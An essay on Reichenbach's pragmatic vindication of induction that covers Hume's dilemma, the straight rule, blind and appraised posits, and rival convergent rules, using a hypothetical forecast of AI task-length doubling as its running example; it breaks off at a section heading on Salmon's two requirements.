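# Reichenbach's pragmatic vindication of induction and the forecasting of new technologies

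## Hume's problem and what a trend forecast assumes

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach developed the pragmatic vindication of induction in the 1930s. Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when we expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us because bread has done so in the past. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1739 that nobody can show this kind of reasoning to be reliable. Reichenbach agreed, but thought people should still use induction because it will succeed if any method of prediction can. His argument bears on forecasts of new technologies because many such forecasts consist of past measurements with a line drawn through them.

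A trend forecast might start from tests that rate AI systems by the longest task they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In this illustrative case, four readings taken six months apart are 7.5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes. The forecaster reasons that the length has doubled every six months, so it will keep doubling, and in two years the systems will complete 16-hour tasks.

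All the evidence in this forecast concerns the past and the conclusion concerns the future. What entitles anyone to the "so"?

### What has to stay the same

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by assuming that some measured feature of its past change, such as its growth rate, will persist. The forecaster assumes only that the doubling time will stay the same, not that the future will resemble the past in every way. She can therefore predict something nobody has seen, such as a system that can do two working days of labour unaided.

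She could have held something else fixed. A more cautious colleague with the same four numbers assumes that the latest gain, 30 minutes in half a year, will continue at that rate, and forecasts three hours where she forecast sixteen. Both assume that the future will resemble the past, but they disagree about how it will.

Hume held that every inference from experience rests on an assumption of this sort. Philosophers now call the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones the uniformity principle. It is hard to state exactly. Reichenbach's former student Wesley Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, pointed out that complete uniformity would mean a world in which nothing ever changes, and our world plainly does change. The weaker claim that every observed regularity will continue is also false. Salmon noted that in each American election someone finds a precinct that has always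 voted for the winner, and sensible people put that down to chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives the example of a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far but has no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next one.

The remaining claim is that some regularities persist. That may well be true, but even a proof of it would not help the two forecasters, because they still could not tell whether the doubling time or the half-hour gain will last. This difficulty is separate from Hume's question of how anyone could establish a uniformity principle at all.

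### Hume's dilemma

Hume answered that nobody could. The steps below follow the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but use the AI forecast instead of his example of bread.

1. The forecast presupposes the uniformity principle. Without it, three past doublings have no bearing on a fourth.
2. Arguments come in two kinds. Demonstrative arguments use reason alone and reach conclusions that nobody can deny without contradiction. Probable arguments, as Hume called them, draw on experience.
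3. Anyone can deny the uniformity principle without contradiction, so no demonstrative argument establishes it.
4. Every probable argument already presupposes the uniformity principle, and an argument for a principle may not presuppose that same principle. So no probable argument establishes it either.
5. That leaves no argument for the principle, and therefore no chain of reasoning from the past doublings to the next one.
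6. An inference with no such chain behind it is unjustified.

Step 3 is easy to accept. Hume asked his readers to imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt and burns like fire. The idea is absurd but not contradictory. It is also not contradictory to suppose that a capability doubles on schedule for years and then stops improving next month.

Most people want to object at step 4, usually by pointing to induction's track record, which includes medicine and bridges, but this reply is circular. Inferring that induction will work because it has worked is itself an induction, and the argument is about whether induction can be justified. A forecaster might make the same mistake by arguing that a trend will continue because it has continued each time people announced its end. Salmon illustrates the problem with a crystal gazer who, when someone challenges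 his method, looks into the ball and reports that crystal gazing has an excellent future and that the scientific method is in for a run of bad luck. If scientists may vouch for their method by using it, he asks, why may he not do the same?

A gambler might always bet against the record, expecting whatever has happened most often to happen least often. If his bets have mostly lost, his own rule gives him a reason to expect them to win from now on. Some philosophers, including Max Black, have replied that an argument can avoid circularity by following a rule without assuming it as a premise. The gambler can give the same reply, which suggests that it does little to justify induction.

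Another defence appeals to mechanism. On this view, the trend will continue because more computing power produces more capable systems, and companies are building more computing power. This is a better argument than a bare line on a chart, but it does not solve Hume's problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives the sceptic's reply that any substantive assumption about how the world is ordered needs reasoning beyond the evidence to support it. People learned from past observation that computing power produces capability, so expecting it to keep doing so still relies on induction.

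Adding "probably" to the forecast changes little either. If "probable" means "happens often", the forecaster is claiming that inductive conclusions often come true, and Hume's argument applies to that claim too. If it means "reasonable to believe on the evidence", then, as Salmon replied, she must explain which rules determine what counts as evidence, and the gambler has rules too. A forecast with wide error bars rests on the same assumption as one without them.

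Philosophers have tried many other solutions, from Kant's attempt to prove by pure reason that every event has a cause to Bayesian schemes that start from prior probabilities. Critics usually object that these rely on an unsupported assumption. Hume did not recommend that anyone stop predicting. He thought custom drives us to predict whether or not we have an argument for it, and he said that as a man who had to act he was "quite satisfied in the point". Scholars still dispute whether he meant to assert step 6 or only to describe how the mind works. Step 6 matters most here because Reichenbach gives it up in his defence of induction.

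### Validating a rule and vindicating it

Step 6 assumes that there is only one way to justify an inference. Herbert Feigl, who helped found the Vienna Circle of scientifically minded philosophers, held that there are two, and that people use the word "justify" for both without distinguishing them.

Validating a rule means deriving it from a higher rule that one already accepts. A forecaster who is asked why she projects the doubling time might answer that projecting growth rates has worked for other technologies. If asked why that matters, she might say that methods that have worked tend to keep working. Feigl (1950), in *De Principiis Non Disputandum…?*, described how such challenges push an argument up to higher rules until it reaches principles that the arguer, at least, considers beyond dispute. For a forecast, the highest rule is induction, and Hume's dilemma is in effect a proof that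 there is no higher rule from which to derive it.

To vindicate a rule is to show that adopting it is a good means to some end. We can ask whether to follow a rule, given what we want, even if nobody can derive the rule from anything. Feigl (1934), in *The Logical Character of the Principle of Induction*, had already prepared the way for this approach by arguing that the principle of induction "is not a proposition at all". He compared it to the rules of a deductive system, such as the rule that lets a logician substitute one equivalent term for another. Such rules are neither true nor false, and anyone who wants to make deductions has to use them. Feigl acknowledged that induction, unlike the rules of deduction, carries no guarantee of success.

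Franz Huber (2017), in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, identified where this approach departs from Hume. He granted the sceptic that no available argument shows, without assuming it, that induction usually leads from true premises to true conclusions. But he denied that only this conclusion would justify induction. A valid argument might show that induction has some other merit, relative to an end we happen to have. That justification would not apply to anyone without the end. A creature with no curiosity and no need to know what happens next would have no reason to follow the rule, though Huber remarked that the problem would not trouble such a creature.

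Everyday vindications rely on induction. *On the Vindication of Induction* (Feigl, 1961) gives the example of a prospector digging for gold. Digging makes sense as a means only if he has some evidence that there is gold in the area. Without any, we would call his expectation wishful thinking. Evidence that induction will succeed would itself have to be inductive, so using it to vindicate induction would again be circular. Anyone who offers the vindication must therefore recommend induction while admitting that he has no reason to think it will succeed. For this reason, Feigl called the vindication of induction a "limiting or degenerate case" of justification.

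Philosophers disputed from early on whether such a recommendation is worth anything. Daniel Kading (1960), in *Concerning Mr. Feigl's “Vindication” of Induction*, observed that Feigl had called the vindication "trivial", although Feigl and Reichenbach both attached a good deal of importance to it.

Reichenbach needed vindication because he had accepted Hume's case against every other way of justifying induction. He had earlier hoped to ground induction in probability, which he and Feigl both understood as the value that a frequency approaches in the long run. Feigl objected that only induction could establish that value (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Herbert Feigl*). Reichenbach therefore argued that induction is the best means available whether or not nature is uniform. His reason, as Hitchcock (2017) summarizes it in *Introductory Essay*, was that induction is reliable if any rule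 for reasoning beyond the evidence is.

### Doubting everything and doubting AI

Few people who distrust the 16-hour forecast are Humean sceptics. Most accept that bread will nourish them and that a bridge's steel will bear roughly the same load tomorrow as it did yesterday, but they think something is wrong with this forecast in particular.

Doubt about induction can be general or selective. Hume's general doubt is that no inference from the observed to the unobserved is justified, whatever its subject. A selective doubter trusts induction about bread and bridges but not about AI. Hume mentioned both doubts together when he wrote that objects change their hidden nature "sometimes, and with regard to some objects", and then asked why this might not happen always and with regard to all of them. The selective doubter accepts that some objects change in this way but does not go on to ask Hume's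 question.

Hume's dilemma gives no reason to doubt one forecast more than another, though selective doubters sometimes invoke it with remarks such as "past performance proves nothing about the future". If it undermines the forecast of continued doubling, it equally undermines the forecast that progress will level off and the expectation that the bridge will hold. Someone who rejects the AI trend but still trusts the bridge has to name a difference between them, and that difference usually rests on induction too. For example, "growth curves in technology flatten sooner or later" is a generalization from past technologies. It may be a good one, but anyone who relies on it is no longer using Hume's argument and is instead having an ordinary argument about which evidence is most relevant.

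Doubting some inductions while accepting others can still be consistent. Several philosophers, including Elliott Sober, Samir Okasha and John Norton, deny that all inductions rely on a single uniformity principle. On their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, each inference has its own factual presupposition. The inference about bread might depend on facts about wheat and digestion, and the inference about AI on facts about whatever has been driving the doublings. Someone could have excellent grounds for the first set of facts and poor grounds for the second. Hume's problem remains, because each presupposition needs support from a further induction with its own presupposition, which creates a regress rather than the circle Hume described. Norton thinks the regress ends harmlessly, while Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn think the sceptic's conclusion still stands.

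The distinction also poses a problem for the forecaster. Even if Reichenbach's argument succeeds completely and induction is the best policy there is, that answers only the general doubter. The selective doubter already agreed that induction is a good policy, and wants to know why it should be applied to this series, with this feature held constant. A defence of induction in general gives no reason to prefer sixteen hours to three.

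One form of selective doubt does concern the foundations of induction, though. Some people say that advanced AI is so radically new that no past case resembles it closely enough to be a guide. This goes further than saying that the evidence is thin. If they are right, the uniformity principle fails in this domain, and so would any defence of induction that depended on it. Reichenbach's defence was supposed not to depend on it. Feigl wrote in 1934 that people who found themselves in "a totally different universe" would still try to generalize from the known to the unknown, and that if they finally gave up after long failure, "even that would be an induction". The first question, then, is whether the vindication still holds in a radically new domain.

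The second question is whether Reichenbach's vindication justifies acting on trend forecasts. He defended a rule without claiming that any particular prediction it yields is true or even probable. A government deciding whether to pass a law based on the 16-hour figure, or a firm deciding whether to build a data centre, would ordinarily want to know how likely the figure is to be correct. The prospector may be right that digging is the only way to find gold and still not know how much money to spend on it.

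## Reichenbach's argument, step by step

Reichenbach published a first version of the argument in 1933. He set it out at length in *Probability and Induction*, the fifth chapter of *Experience and Prediction* (1938), and returned to it in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). He accepted Hume's dilemma but thought Hume had "demanded too much" by asking for a proof that the conclusion of an inductive inference is true.

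Reichenbach gave the example of a physician with a gravely ill patient. The physician does not know whether an operation will save the man, but he knows that "if there is any remedy, it is an operation". That is reason enough to operate, even though he cannot say how likely the operation is to work.

The physician, like Feigl's prospector, already relies on induction, and Reichenbach used the case only for its logical form. He needed an argument for induction itself that did not depend on experience. He thought definitions and mathematics would be enough, provided he first defined "works" precisely.

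### What induction is for

Reichenbach held that the aim of induction is "to find series of events whose frequency of occurrence converges ...". He offered this as a more precise replacement for the usual view that induction aims to foresee the future, which he found vague. A series here is a run of cases of one sort, such as throws of a die or patients with a certain disease. The frequency is the share of cases so far that have the feature of interest.

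Reichenbach argued that finding the limit of a frequency is a wider aim than Hume's, though it may seem narrower because someone about to eat a loaf wants to know whether that loaf will nourish her. If B always follows A, the frequency of B among cases of A is 1, and he thought Hume had considered only strict laws of this kind. Reichenbach's aim also covers statistical laws, under which B might follow A in 80 percent of cases. He took a probability to be a limiting frequency, so he held that anyone who knows the limits has all the probabilities she needs to make decisions.

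Reichenbach called a world "predictable" if it is orderly enough for people to construct series with limits, and he admitted that nobody knows whether ours is. He did not require every series to converge. He also counted a series whose frequency swings forever between two values as predictable if an observer could describe it using smaller series that do have limits.

### The straight rule and the proof

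Suppose that *m* of the first *n* cases have the feature. The observed frequency is

hₙ = m / n

Under the straight rule, the observer takes hₙ as the value that the frequency will approach. When more cases come in, she recalculates hₙ and discards the old estimate.

The frequency hₙ has a limit *p* if, for every margin ε greater than zero, there is some number *N* such that hₙ lies within ε of *p* for every *n* from *N* onwards. However small the margin, the frequency eventually stays within it. Reichenbach called *N* the "place of convergence" for the margin ε.

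The proof takes four lines:

1. Suppose the series has a limit *p*, and pick any margin ε.
2. By the definition of a limit, there is an *N* such that hₙ lies within ε of *p* whenever *n* is at least *N*.
3. The straight rule's estimate after *n* cases is hₙ.
4. So from case *N* onwards, every estimate that follows the straight rule lies within ε of *p*.

The guarantee follows almost immediately from the definition, because the estimate and the quantity that converges are the same number. However, the definition implies that *N* exists without giving its size, and an observer who has passed *N* cannot tell that she has.

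Briesen's *In Defence of Science* gives the hypothetical example of 1,000 people who have eaten death cap mushrooms, 800 of whom died. The table below adds invented counts for the earlier stages and assumes that the true limit is 0.79, which nobody in the example knows. Its last two columns follow a man Reichenbach imagined as a contrast, who always adds a fixed amount, here 0.1, to the frequency he has observed.

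| People observed | Deaths | Straight rule's estimate | Error | Estimate with 0.1 added | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 73 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

After ten cases, the follower of the straight rule thinks that most people survive the mushroom, and she is badly wrong. After a hundred, her estimate is still off by more than 0.05, while the man who adds 0.1 to the observed frequency is within that margin. After a thousand, the reverse is true. As the observed frequency approaches 0.79, his estimates approach 0.89, so from some point on they stay outside the margin however much data he collects.

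She may not stay within the margin, though. If only 600 of the next 1,000 people die, the frequency drops to 0.70 and she is outside the margin again. If the series has a limit, this can happen only a finite number of times, but she does not know how many.

The man with the bad rule did better at two of the three stages. The proof allows this because it concerns only the long run. The same guarantee also holds for an asymptotic rule, whose correction shrinks to zero as cases accumulate. Since *N* may be larger than any number of cases people will ever observe, Reichenbach said he needed a "practical limit", one that becomes apparent within the reach of human observation.

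### The premises one by one

Briesen reconstructs the full argument as three premises and a conclusion:

- (i) Either the world behaves uniformly, so that there are limiting frequencies, or it does not.
- (ii) If there are limiting frequencies, induction is guaranteed to find them in the long run.
- (iii) If there are none, no method of prediction will succeed, whether inductive or not.
- (iv) Therefore induction is optimal: it is guaranteed to be no worse than other methods, and it may be better.

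Reichenbach argues by cases and does not need to know which case is actual. He avoids Hume's objection because he never has to assert the uniformity principle, which appears only as one half of an "either … or".

Premise (i) is true by logic if uniformity is defined as the existence of limiting frequencies, since they either exist or do not. People can object to that definition. Shaffer (2017), in *Grounding Reichenbach's Pragmatic Vindication of Induction*, agrees with Salmon that the choice between a uniform and a non-uniform world is a false one, because a world can be more or less uniform. Shaffer rebuilds the argument with a scale of uniformity from 0 to 1 and concludes that it still holds. A simpler repair is to apply the argument to one series at a time, because each series either has a limit or does not, whatever the rest of the world is like.

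Premise (ii) is a mathematical claim, and the four-line proof establishes it. Reichenbach thought this solved a puzzle for philosophers of his school, who held that logic only unpacks what the premises already contain. They were troubled by how logic could then justify an inference that goes beyond its premises. He replied that the proof shows only how a procedure relates to an aim, which logic can do, and not that the inductive conclusion is true.

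The serious dispute is over premise (iii). If "succeed" means "find a limiting frequency", the premise is trivially true, since nobody can find what does not exist. If it means "predict events correctly", the premise is, as Briesen puts it, "simply false". A soothsayer might correctly foresee whether each person who eats a death cap will die, even if the deaths have no limiting frequency. Reichenbach knew of such cases and replied that the soothsayer's correct predictions would form a series with its own limit. This reply shifts the argument from predicting events to judging methods.

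The word "succeed" must have the same meaning throughout the argument, and neither possible meaning gives Reichenbach everything he wants. If it means finding limits, premises (ii) and (iii) both hold, but the conclusion is only that no method does better than induction at finding limits in the long run. If it means predicting correctly, the conclusion would be much more valuable, but (iii) fails and (ii) looks doubtful.

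Reichenbach, in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, counted among probability series one in which an event happens exactly every other time, so that its limiting frequency is one half. A forecaster who knows only this frequency will predict the next case no better than a coin toss, while anyone who has noticed the alternation will be right every time. The forecaster can find the pattern by induction if she looks only at the cases immediately after an occurrence, since the event has never happened in those. But she has to think of looking at those cases herself, because the straight rule covers only what to infer from a series once she has chosen it.

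The conclusion also compares methods of prediction only with one another, which leaves out the option of making no prediction. Briesen observes that if there are no limiting frequencies, people who suspend judgment avoid the false beliefs that people who use induction acquire. Induction is therefore not always the best policy for someone who wants to avoid error as well as gain truths. Briesen thinks the only reply is that people have to act, and so have to predict. Reichenbach had said much the same about a driver who wants to go right and must turn the wheel one way or the other.

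This works for the driver, but it makes the vindication depend on practical need, which varies. Someone asked for a forecast can often decline to give one.

### Necessary, sufficient or optimal

Reichenbach promised to show that induction is a necessary condition of success. He changed this claim partway through *Probability and Induction*, and readers who miss the change will think he proved more than he did.

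Calling induction *necessary* means that nobody can succeed without it. The physician makes this kind of claim about the operation, since he thinks nothing else could save the patient. Reichenbach's example of the explorer Magellan is similar, because Magellan could find a passage through the Americas only by sailing along the coast until he came to one. But the straight rule is not necessary in this sense, since a different rule might reach the same limit, perhaps sooner, and a clairvoyant might simply name it. Reichenbach conceded this when he considered rules that add a shrinking correction.

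Induction is *sufficient* if whoever uses it will succeed. This is true when the series has a limit, but Hume showed that nobody can guarantee success without that condition.

The surviving claim is that induction is *optimal*, meaning that if any method leads to the limit, the straight rule will too. To match it, the physician would have to say "if anything will save this man, an operation will", which is weaker than what he actually said because it leaves open that a drug might save the man as well. The weaker statement still gives a doctor who knows nothing about the drug a good reason to operate, but no reason to ignore evidence that the drug works faster.

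Reichenbach kept the word "necessary" but applied it to the "applicability" of the inductive principle, which he called a necessary condition of there being a limit. This follows from the four-line proof, which shows that if a limit exists, the rule works. So if the rule never works, there is no limit. Reichenbach's statement is correct, but it does not imply that a forecaster must use the rule.

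### Posits, blind and appraised

The guarantee covers the whole run of estimates, but a person who has to act today has only the latest one. Reichenbach found that the guarantee implies nothing directly about that single estimate, so he introduced the notion of a posit, a statement that someone treats as true for the purpose of action without claiming that it is true. For example, a gambler who bets on a horse acts on the statement that the horse will win, though he may think it quite likely to lose.

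For some posits the gambler knows the odds. If he bets that a die will not show a one, he will win five throws in six. Reichenbach held that, strictly, this probability belongs to the whole class of throws and a single throw has no probability of its own. He therefore used the word "weight" for the number that a person carries over from the class to the single case.

Weights are useful because they let people price uncertain things. Reichenbach mentioned a creditor who needs money now and sells his claim on a debtor who may never pay. If four in five similar debtors pay, a claim for $1,000 is worth about $800. The creditor has to decide which debtors count as similar, and Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. A doctor judging the chances of a forty-year-old with tuberculosis should use the death rate among forty-year-olds with the disease, and the rate for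 a still narrower class once she has taken an X-ray.

A posit with a known weight is an appraised posit. The straight rule yields what Reichenbach called a blind posit, whose weight is unknown. For example, an observer who has seen 800 deaths in 1,000 cases posits that the limit is near 0.8, but she does not know how likely that is. Reichenbach thought this was the best posit she could make, but added that it might still be "a rather bad one".

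Reichenbach thought she is justified in making a blind posit because she can correct it as she goes along. She acts as though she had already passed the place of convergence, and changes her estimate if later cases show that she had not. He called this the method of anticipation.

Most people believe that the sun will rise, rather than only wagering that it will. Reichenbach said that nobody can justify this belief, but he saw no reason to talk people out of it, because it leads them to act as they would if they had only wagered. He thought that whether to encourage the belief was a social question, not a philosophical one.

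### How one induction corrects another

Scientists seldom rely on a single series. They use the results of one induction to check another, and Reichenbach gave these "concatenated inductions" the credit for most of the success of science. His simplest example concerns melting. When he wrote, chemists had found that almost every substance melts if they heat it enough, but they had never melted carbon. In simplified form, with the temperature rising from left to right, their records looked like this:

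| Substance | Lowest | | | | Highest reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | solid | solid | liquid | liquid | liquid |
| Iron | solid | solid | solid | liquid | liquid |
| Carbon | solid | solid | solid | solid | solid |

Anyone who applies the straight rule along the bottom row will conclude that carbon never melts. But every other substance in the table melts at some temperature, so carbon probably does too, and the chemists have not heated it enough. Here an induction about a collection of series overrides an induction about one of them. Chemists did reason this way, and Reichenbach's point was that they were still using induction.

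Someone who expects AI progress to level off because other technologies did is likewise generalizing across different series, while the forecaster who projects the doubling time is extrapolating from a single series.

Reichenbach illustrates the correction with a numerical example. Three urns hold white and black balls, and the share of white is 1/4 in the first, 1/2 in the second and 3/4 in the third. A woman picks an urn at random and draws four balls from it, putting each one back before the next draw. Three of the four draws are white, so by the straight rule she posits that the share of white in her urn is 3/4.

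Because she knows how the urns were filled, she can go further and ask how likely it is that this posit is right. If the share of white is *r*, the chance of drawing exactly three white balls in four is 4 × r³ × (1 − r). This comes to 3/64 for the urn with one quarter, 16/64 for the urn with one half and 27/64 for the urn with three quarters. She was equally likely to pick any of them, so the weight of her posit is

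27 / (3 + 16 + 27) = 27/46, or about 0.59.

Her posit was blind at first but now has a weight, and it is still her best choice. The figure 0.59 is a second-level probability, meaning the probability that another probability has a certain value.

Now suppose that there are twenty urns, that nineteen of them have one quarter white, and that only one has three quarters. The same four draws give

27 / (19 × 3 + 27) = 27/84 = 9/28, or about 0.32.

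The other possibility, one quarter white, has a weight of about 0.68. She should therefore posit 1/4 and attribute her three white balls out of four to chance. The straight rule, applied to the four draws alone, would have given 3/4, but she corrects that answer using a wider set of information.

Reichenbach argued that causal explanations connect inductions and do not replace them. He was answering philosophers who thought that science also used a better kind of reasoning, which reveals causes where induction only counts cases, and he took up their favourite example. Galileo had found a law for falling bodies and Kepler had found laws for the motion of the planets, each by generalizing from measurements. Newton then found one formula that covers both. For Reichenbach, the gain was that Galileo's measurements now also supported Kepler's laws, and Kepler's measurements supported Galileo's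 law, much as the rows for copper and iron support a conclusion about carbon. On this account, a causal explanation makes each induction more secure by connecting it to a larger body of inductions.

### Why the whole system stays blind

The woman could appraise her posit only because she knew what was in the urns and how she had picked one. In real research, people have to estimate this information from other frequencies, and those estimates are posits too. They can appraise these posits by bringing in more series, but that requires further posits that nobody has appraised yet, so each step replaces one blind posit with another at a higher level.

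Reichenbach concluded that "the system of knowledge, as a whole, is a blind posit". Even the expectation that the sun will rise tomorrow has a weight that depends on higher posits whose weights nobody knows. He could not exclude the possibility that all of those higher weights are close to zero, in which case every probability people have ever calculated would be worthless. He repeated his original answer that as long as people do not know they will fail, they do best to make the wager that will succeed if success is possible.

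The philosopher Laurence BonJour, whom Shaffer quotes, objected that this answer is compatible with the deepest scepticism. Reichenbach would hardly have disputed this, since he offered the vindication without claiming that inductive conclusions are likely to be true.

He did claim in *Probability and Induction* that a network of inductions has one further advantage, which is that it will lead to success earlier than a single induction. He wrote that mathematics alone can prove this. The convergence proof cannot establish it, since it gives no information about speed. The urns also suggest that the claim needs a condition. If the woman happens to have picked the one urn in twenty that is three quarters white, the straight rule gave her the right answer after four draws and the correction moved her away from it. Such corrections help in most cases when the background information is accurate,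 but its accuracy is one of the things that people posit blindly.

### Primitive and advanced knowledge

Reichenbach later added a condition to the rule. In a 1949 wording that Shaffer quotes, the observer projects the frequency she has seen only if she knows nothing about second-level probabilities. The straight rule therefore applies in what Shaffer calls the "primitive state of knowledge", in which a person has one series and no earlier inductions to draw on. In an advanced state, she has other series to compare it with, and she should use what she knows to weigh the estimate and, if necessary, change it.

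Two people who watch the same four draws can therefore both follow Reichenbach and reach different answers. One who knows nothing about the urns posits 3/4, while one who knows that nineteen of the twenty urns are mostly black posits 1/4.

Nearly all actual prediction takes place in the advanced state. Reichenbach said that people make most inductive inferences within a network of others, and that they can calculate the weight of some of them. But he insisted that there will always be others whose weight nobody knows, and that a justification of induction has to deal with those without using probabilities. The vindication does this for the blind posits, on which everything else rests. The appraised posits get their support from evidence, in the ordinary way.

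Suppose a forecaster has four measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. If she also knows how other technologies grew, or what has been driving this one, she is not in the primitive state, and Reichenbach's argument does not require her to project the measurements and ignore the rest of what she knows. A critic who says that AI is too new for any past case to be relevant is denying that she has this further knowledge. If the critic is right, she is in the primitive state, with only one short series and a blind posit about where it leads.

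## The long run and the many rules that share the guarantee

Reichenbach's proof is about what happens to estimates as a series continues forever, but people act on estimates they make early. Suppose an observer has seen seven successes in ten cases. The straight rule gives her an estimate of 0.70, and if the series has a limit, her estimates will eventually stay close to it. She might ask how close 0.70 already is to that limit, and why she should use this rule when others carry the same guarantee. Both questions arise for any series, however familiar its subject.

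### No number of cases is enough

A pollster who interviews 1,000 people chosen at random can say that her figure is probably within about three percentage points of the truth. Random selection makes the interviews behave like independent draws with the same chance each time, so probability theory can bound the likely error. Reichenbach could not use this reasoning, because only induction could establish that a series in nature behaves like random draws.

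Without some such assumption, ten cases put no bound on the error. Seven successes in the first ten are compatible with any limit from 0 to 1. If the next ninety cases are all failures, the frequency drops to 0.07.

No number of observed cases guarantees that the straight rule's estimate is within 0.1 of the limit. For example, a series could have a million successes followed by nothing but failures. After a million cases the estimate would be 1, but the limit would be 0. The same construction works for any other number of cases.

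Critics often express this complaint in a phrase associated with the economist John Maynard Keynes, "in the long run we are all dead". Huber answers that Reichenbach only showed that a rule is a means to an end, and did not claim that anyone has that end or ought to. He compares convergence with logical consistency. Consistent beliefs are true in some possible world, which need not be ours. Consistency is a weak recommendation, but inconsistent beliefs are worse, and he thinks estimates that never converge are likewise worse than those that do.

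This is a fair defence of the proof, but it concedes the argument to anyone with a deadline. The comparison with consistency doesn't work for her either. If she needs only one estimate, after a hundred cases, a rule that does well for a hundred cases and produces nonsense afterwards would suit her.

### The practical limit

In *Probability and Induction*, Reichenbach conceded that a series might converge so late that the part people can observe gives no sign of it, and that for us such a series would be no different from one without a limit. But he had never assumed that series converge, so late convergence was only one more way the wager might fail. He compared the situation to that of a fisherman in unexplored waters, whom he advised to cast his net even though the man cannot find out beforehand whether there are any fish.

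Reichenbach restated his aim as finding a practical limit that people can observe. This aim also covers some series that never converge but stay roughly steady for a long time.

Reichenbach can still argue by cases, without assuming as a premise that the observed frequency settles within our reach. Either it does or it does not. If it does, the straight rule's estimates settle too, because they equal the observed frequencies.

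The difficulty is in the other half of the argument, which was supposed to show that no other method succeeds where the straight rule fails. Given unlimited time, any rule that finds the limit ends up at the same value as the straight rule, but with a deadline it may not. For example, an invented series begins with seven successes in ten cases, then produces exactly one success in every five, so its limit is 0.20. The last column of the table shows a rival rule that subtracts 5/*n* from the observed frequency after *n* cases.

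| Cases | Successes | Straight rule | Straight rule minus 5/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 205 | 0.205 | 0.20 |

If the observer's estimate must be within 0.05 of the limit by the fiftieth case, the rival rule succeeds where the straight rule fails. So when the aim includes a deadline, the straight rule can fail even if another method succeeds.

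Reichenbach could answer that this series has no practical limit by the fiftieth case, since the observed frequency has not settled by then. That is correct, but it makes the claim true by definition, and the rival's estimate is still right. To restore the original claim, he would have to assume a uniformity principle, namely that the series we meet do not begin in such misleading ways.

*Inference, practice and theory*, an article in *Synthese*, abandons the claim that induction will succeed if success is possible, because we cannot hope to prove it. It proposes to complete the vindication by showing that induction may succeed and that no alternative is a rational way of trying. A defender of this version has to explain why subtracting 5/*n* is irrational without appealing to the rule's poor record, since that would be an induction.

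Reichenbach proposed to remedy slow convergence by combining many inductions into a network, which he thought would find limits sooner. Creary (1969), in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, judged his arguments for this "grossly unsatisfactory".

### A rule for every forecast

Reichenbach knew that the straight rule was not the only one with the guarantee. He wrote the general form as

hₙ + cₙ

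where hₙ is the observed frequency and cₙ is a correction that may take any values as long as it shrinks to zero. The straight rule is the case in which the correction is always zero. With *m* successes in *n* cases, and seven in ten so far, three such rules give:

- the straight rule, *m*/*n*: 7/10 = 0.70
- Laplace's rule, (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2): 8/12 = 0.67
- the straight rule minus 5/*n*: 2/10 = 0.20

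The second is named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then applying the straight rule. The third, as stated, can give a negative number, so from here on it gives 0 in those cases.

A forecaster can add more imaginary cases than Laplace did. An enthusiast who adds fifty imaginary successes gets 57/60, or 0.95. The next table shows how the estimates change if 70 percent of the real cases continue to be successes.

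| Rule | 7 of 10 | 70 of 100 | 700 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight rule | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.700 |
| Straight rule minus 5/*n* | 0.200 | 0.650 | 0.695 |
| Fifty imaginary successes | 0.950 | 0.800 | 0.714 |

All four rules converge. The number of imaginary cases and the 5 in 5/*n* stay fixed as the real cases increase, so any correction shrinks to zero. If we allow fractions of a case, we can get any estimate between 0 and 1 by choosing the number of imaginary cases. So some convergent rule gives whatever forecast someone would like to make today.

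Nielsen and Wofsey give a more general proof in *Speed-Optimal Induction and Dynamic Coherence*. If a rule assigns arbitrary estimates to a finite number of possible records and follows the straight rule for all others, it still converges, because a finite number of exceptions doesn't affect the limit.

Huber accepts this and rewords the conclusion to say that someone who wants to converge on limiting frequencies should follow some rule that is equivalent to the straight rule for that purpose. He compares the rules to different sets of axioms for the same logic, which all let people derive the same things. I think the comparison is hard to apply to forecasting, because an observer with ten cases who picks a different rule may change her estimate from 0.95 to 0.20.

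### Simplicity and smallest risk

Reichenbach gave two reasons for preferring the straight rule to its rivals. One, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that it is "easier to handle, owing to its descriptive simplicity". Simplicity is a good reason for choosing between methods that give the same answer, as when a surveyor chooses metres over yards, but these rules agree only in the limit. Before that, how easy a rule is to calculate has no bearing on whether its result is accurate.

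His other reason was that the straight rule carries the "smallest risk". A correction will bring the estimates close to the limit sooner if it is chosen well and later if it is chosen badly. Someone who knows nothing about the series cannot tell which it will do, so he advised her to use no correction.

But the straight rule has no correction only because Reichenbach measured the other rules against it. If we start from Laplace's rule instead, the straight rule has a correction, which may also help or hurt.

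Statisticians have an exact measure of risk, the average squared error of an estimate. To apply it we have to assume what Reichenbach could not, that the cases are independent and that each has the same chance *p* of success. The average squared errors after *n* cases are then

- straight rule: *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*
- Laplace's rule: [*np*(1 − *p*) + (1 − 2*p*)²]/(*n* + 2)²

With ten cases, the expected squared error of each rule is largest when *p* is one half. It is then 0.025 for the straight rule and 0.017 for Laplace's, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.16 and 0.13. Laplace's rule is therefore safer in the worst case. But if *p* is 0 or 1, the straight rule makes no error, while Laplace's rule is off by 1/12.

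Reichenbach wrote that the choice among these rules was "not of a great relevance", because they all reach the same value if people continue them long enough. But an observer with only ten cases still faces the problem of the long run.

### Salmon's two requirements

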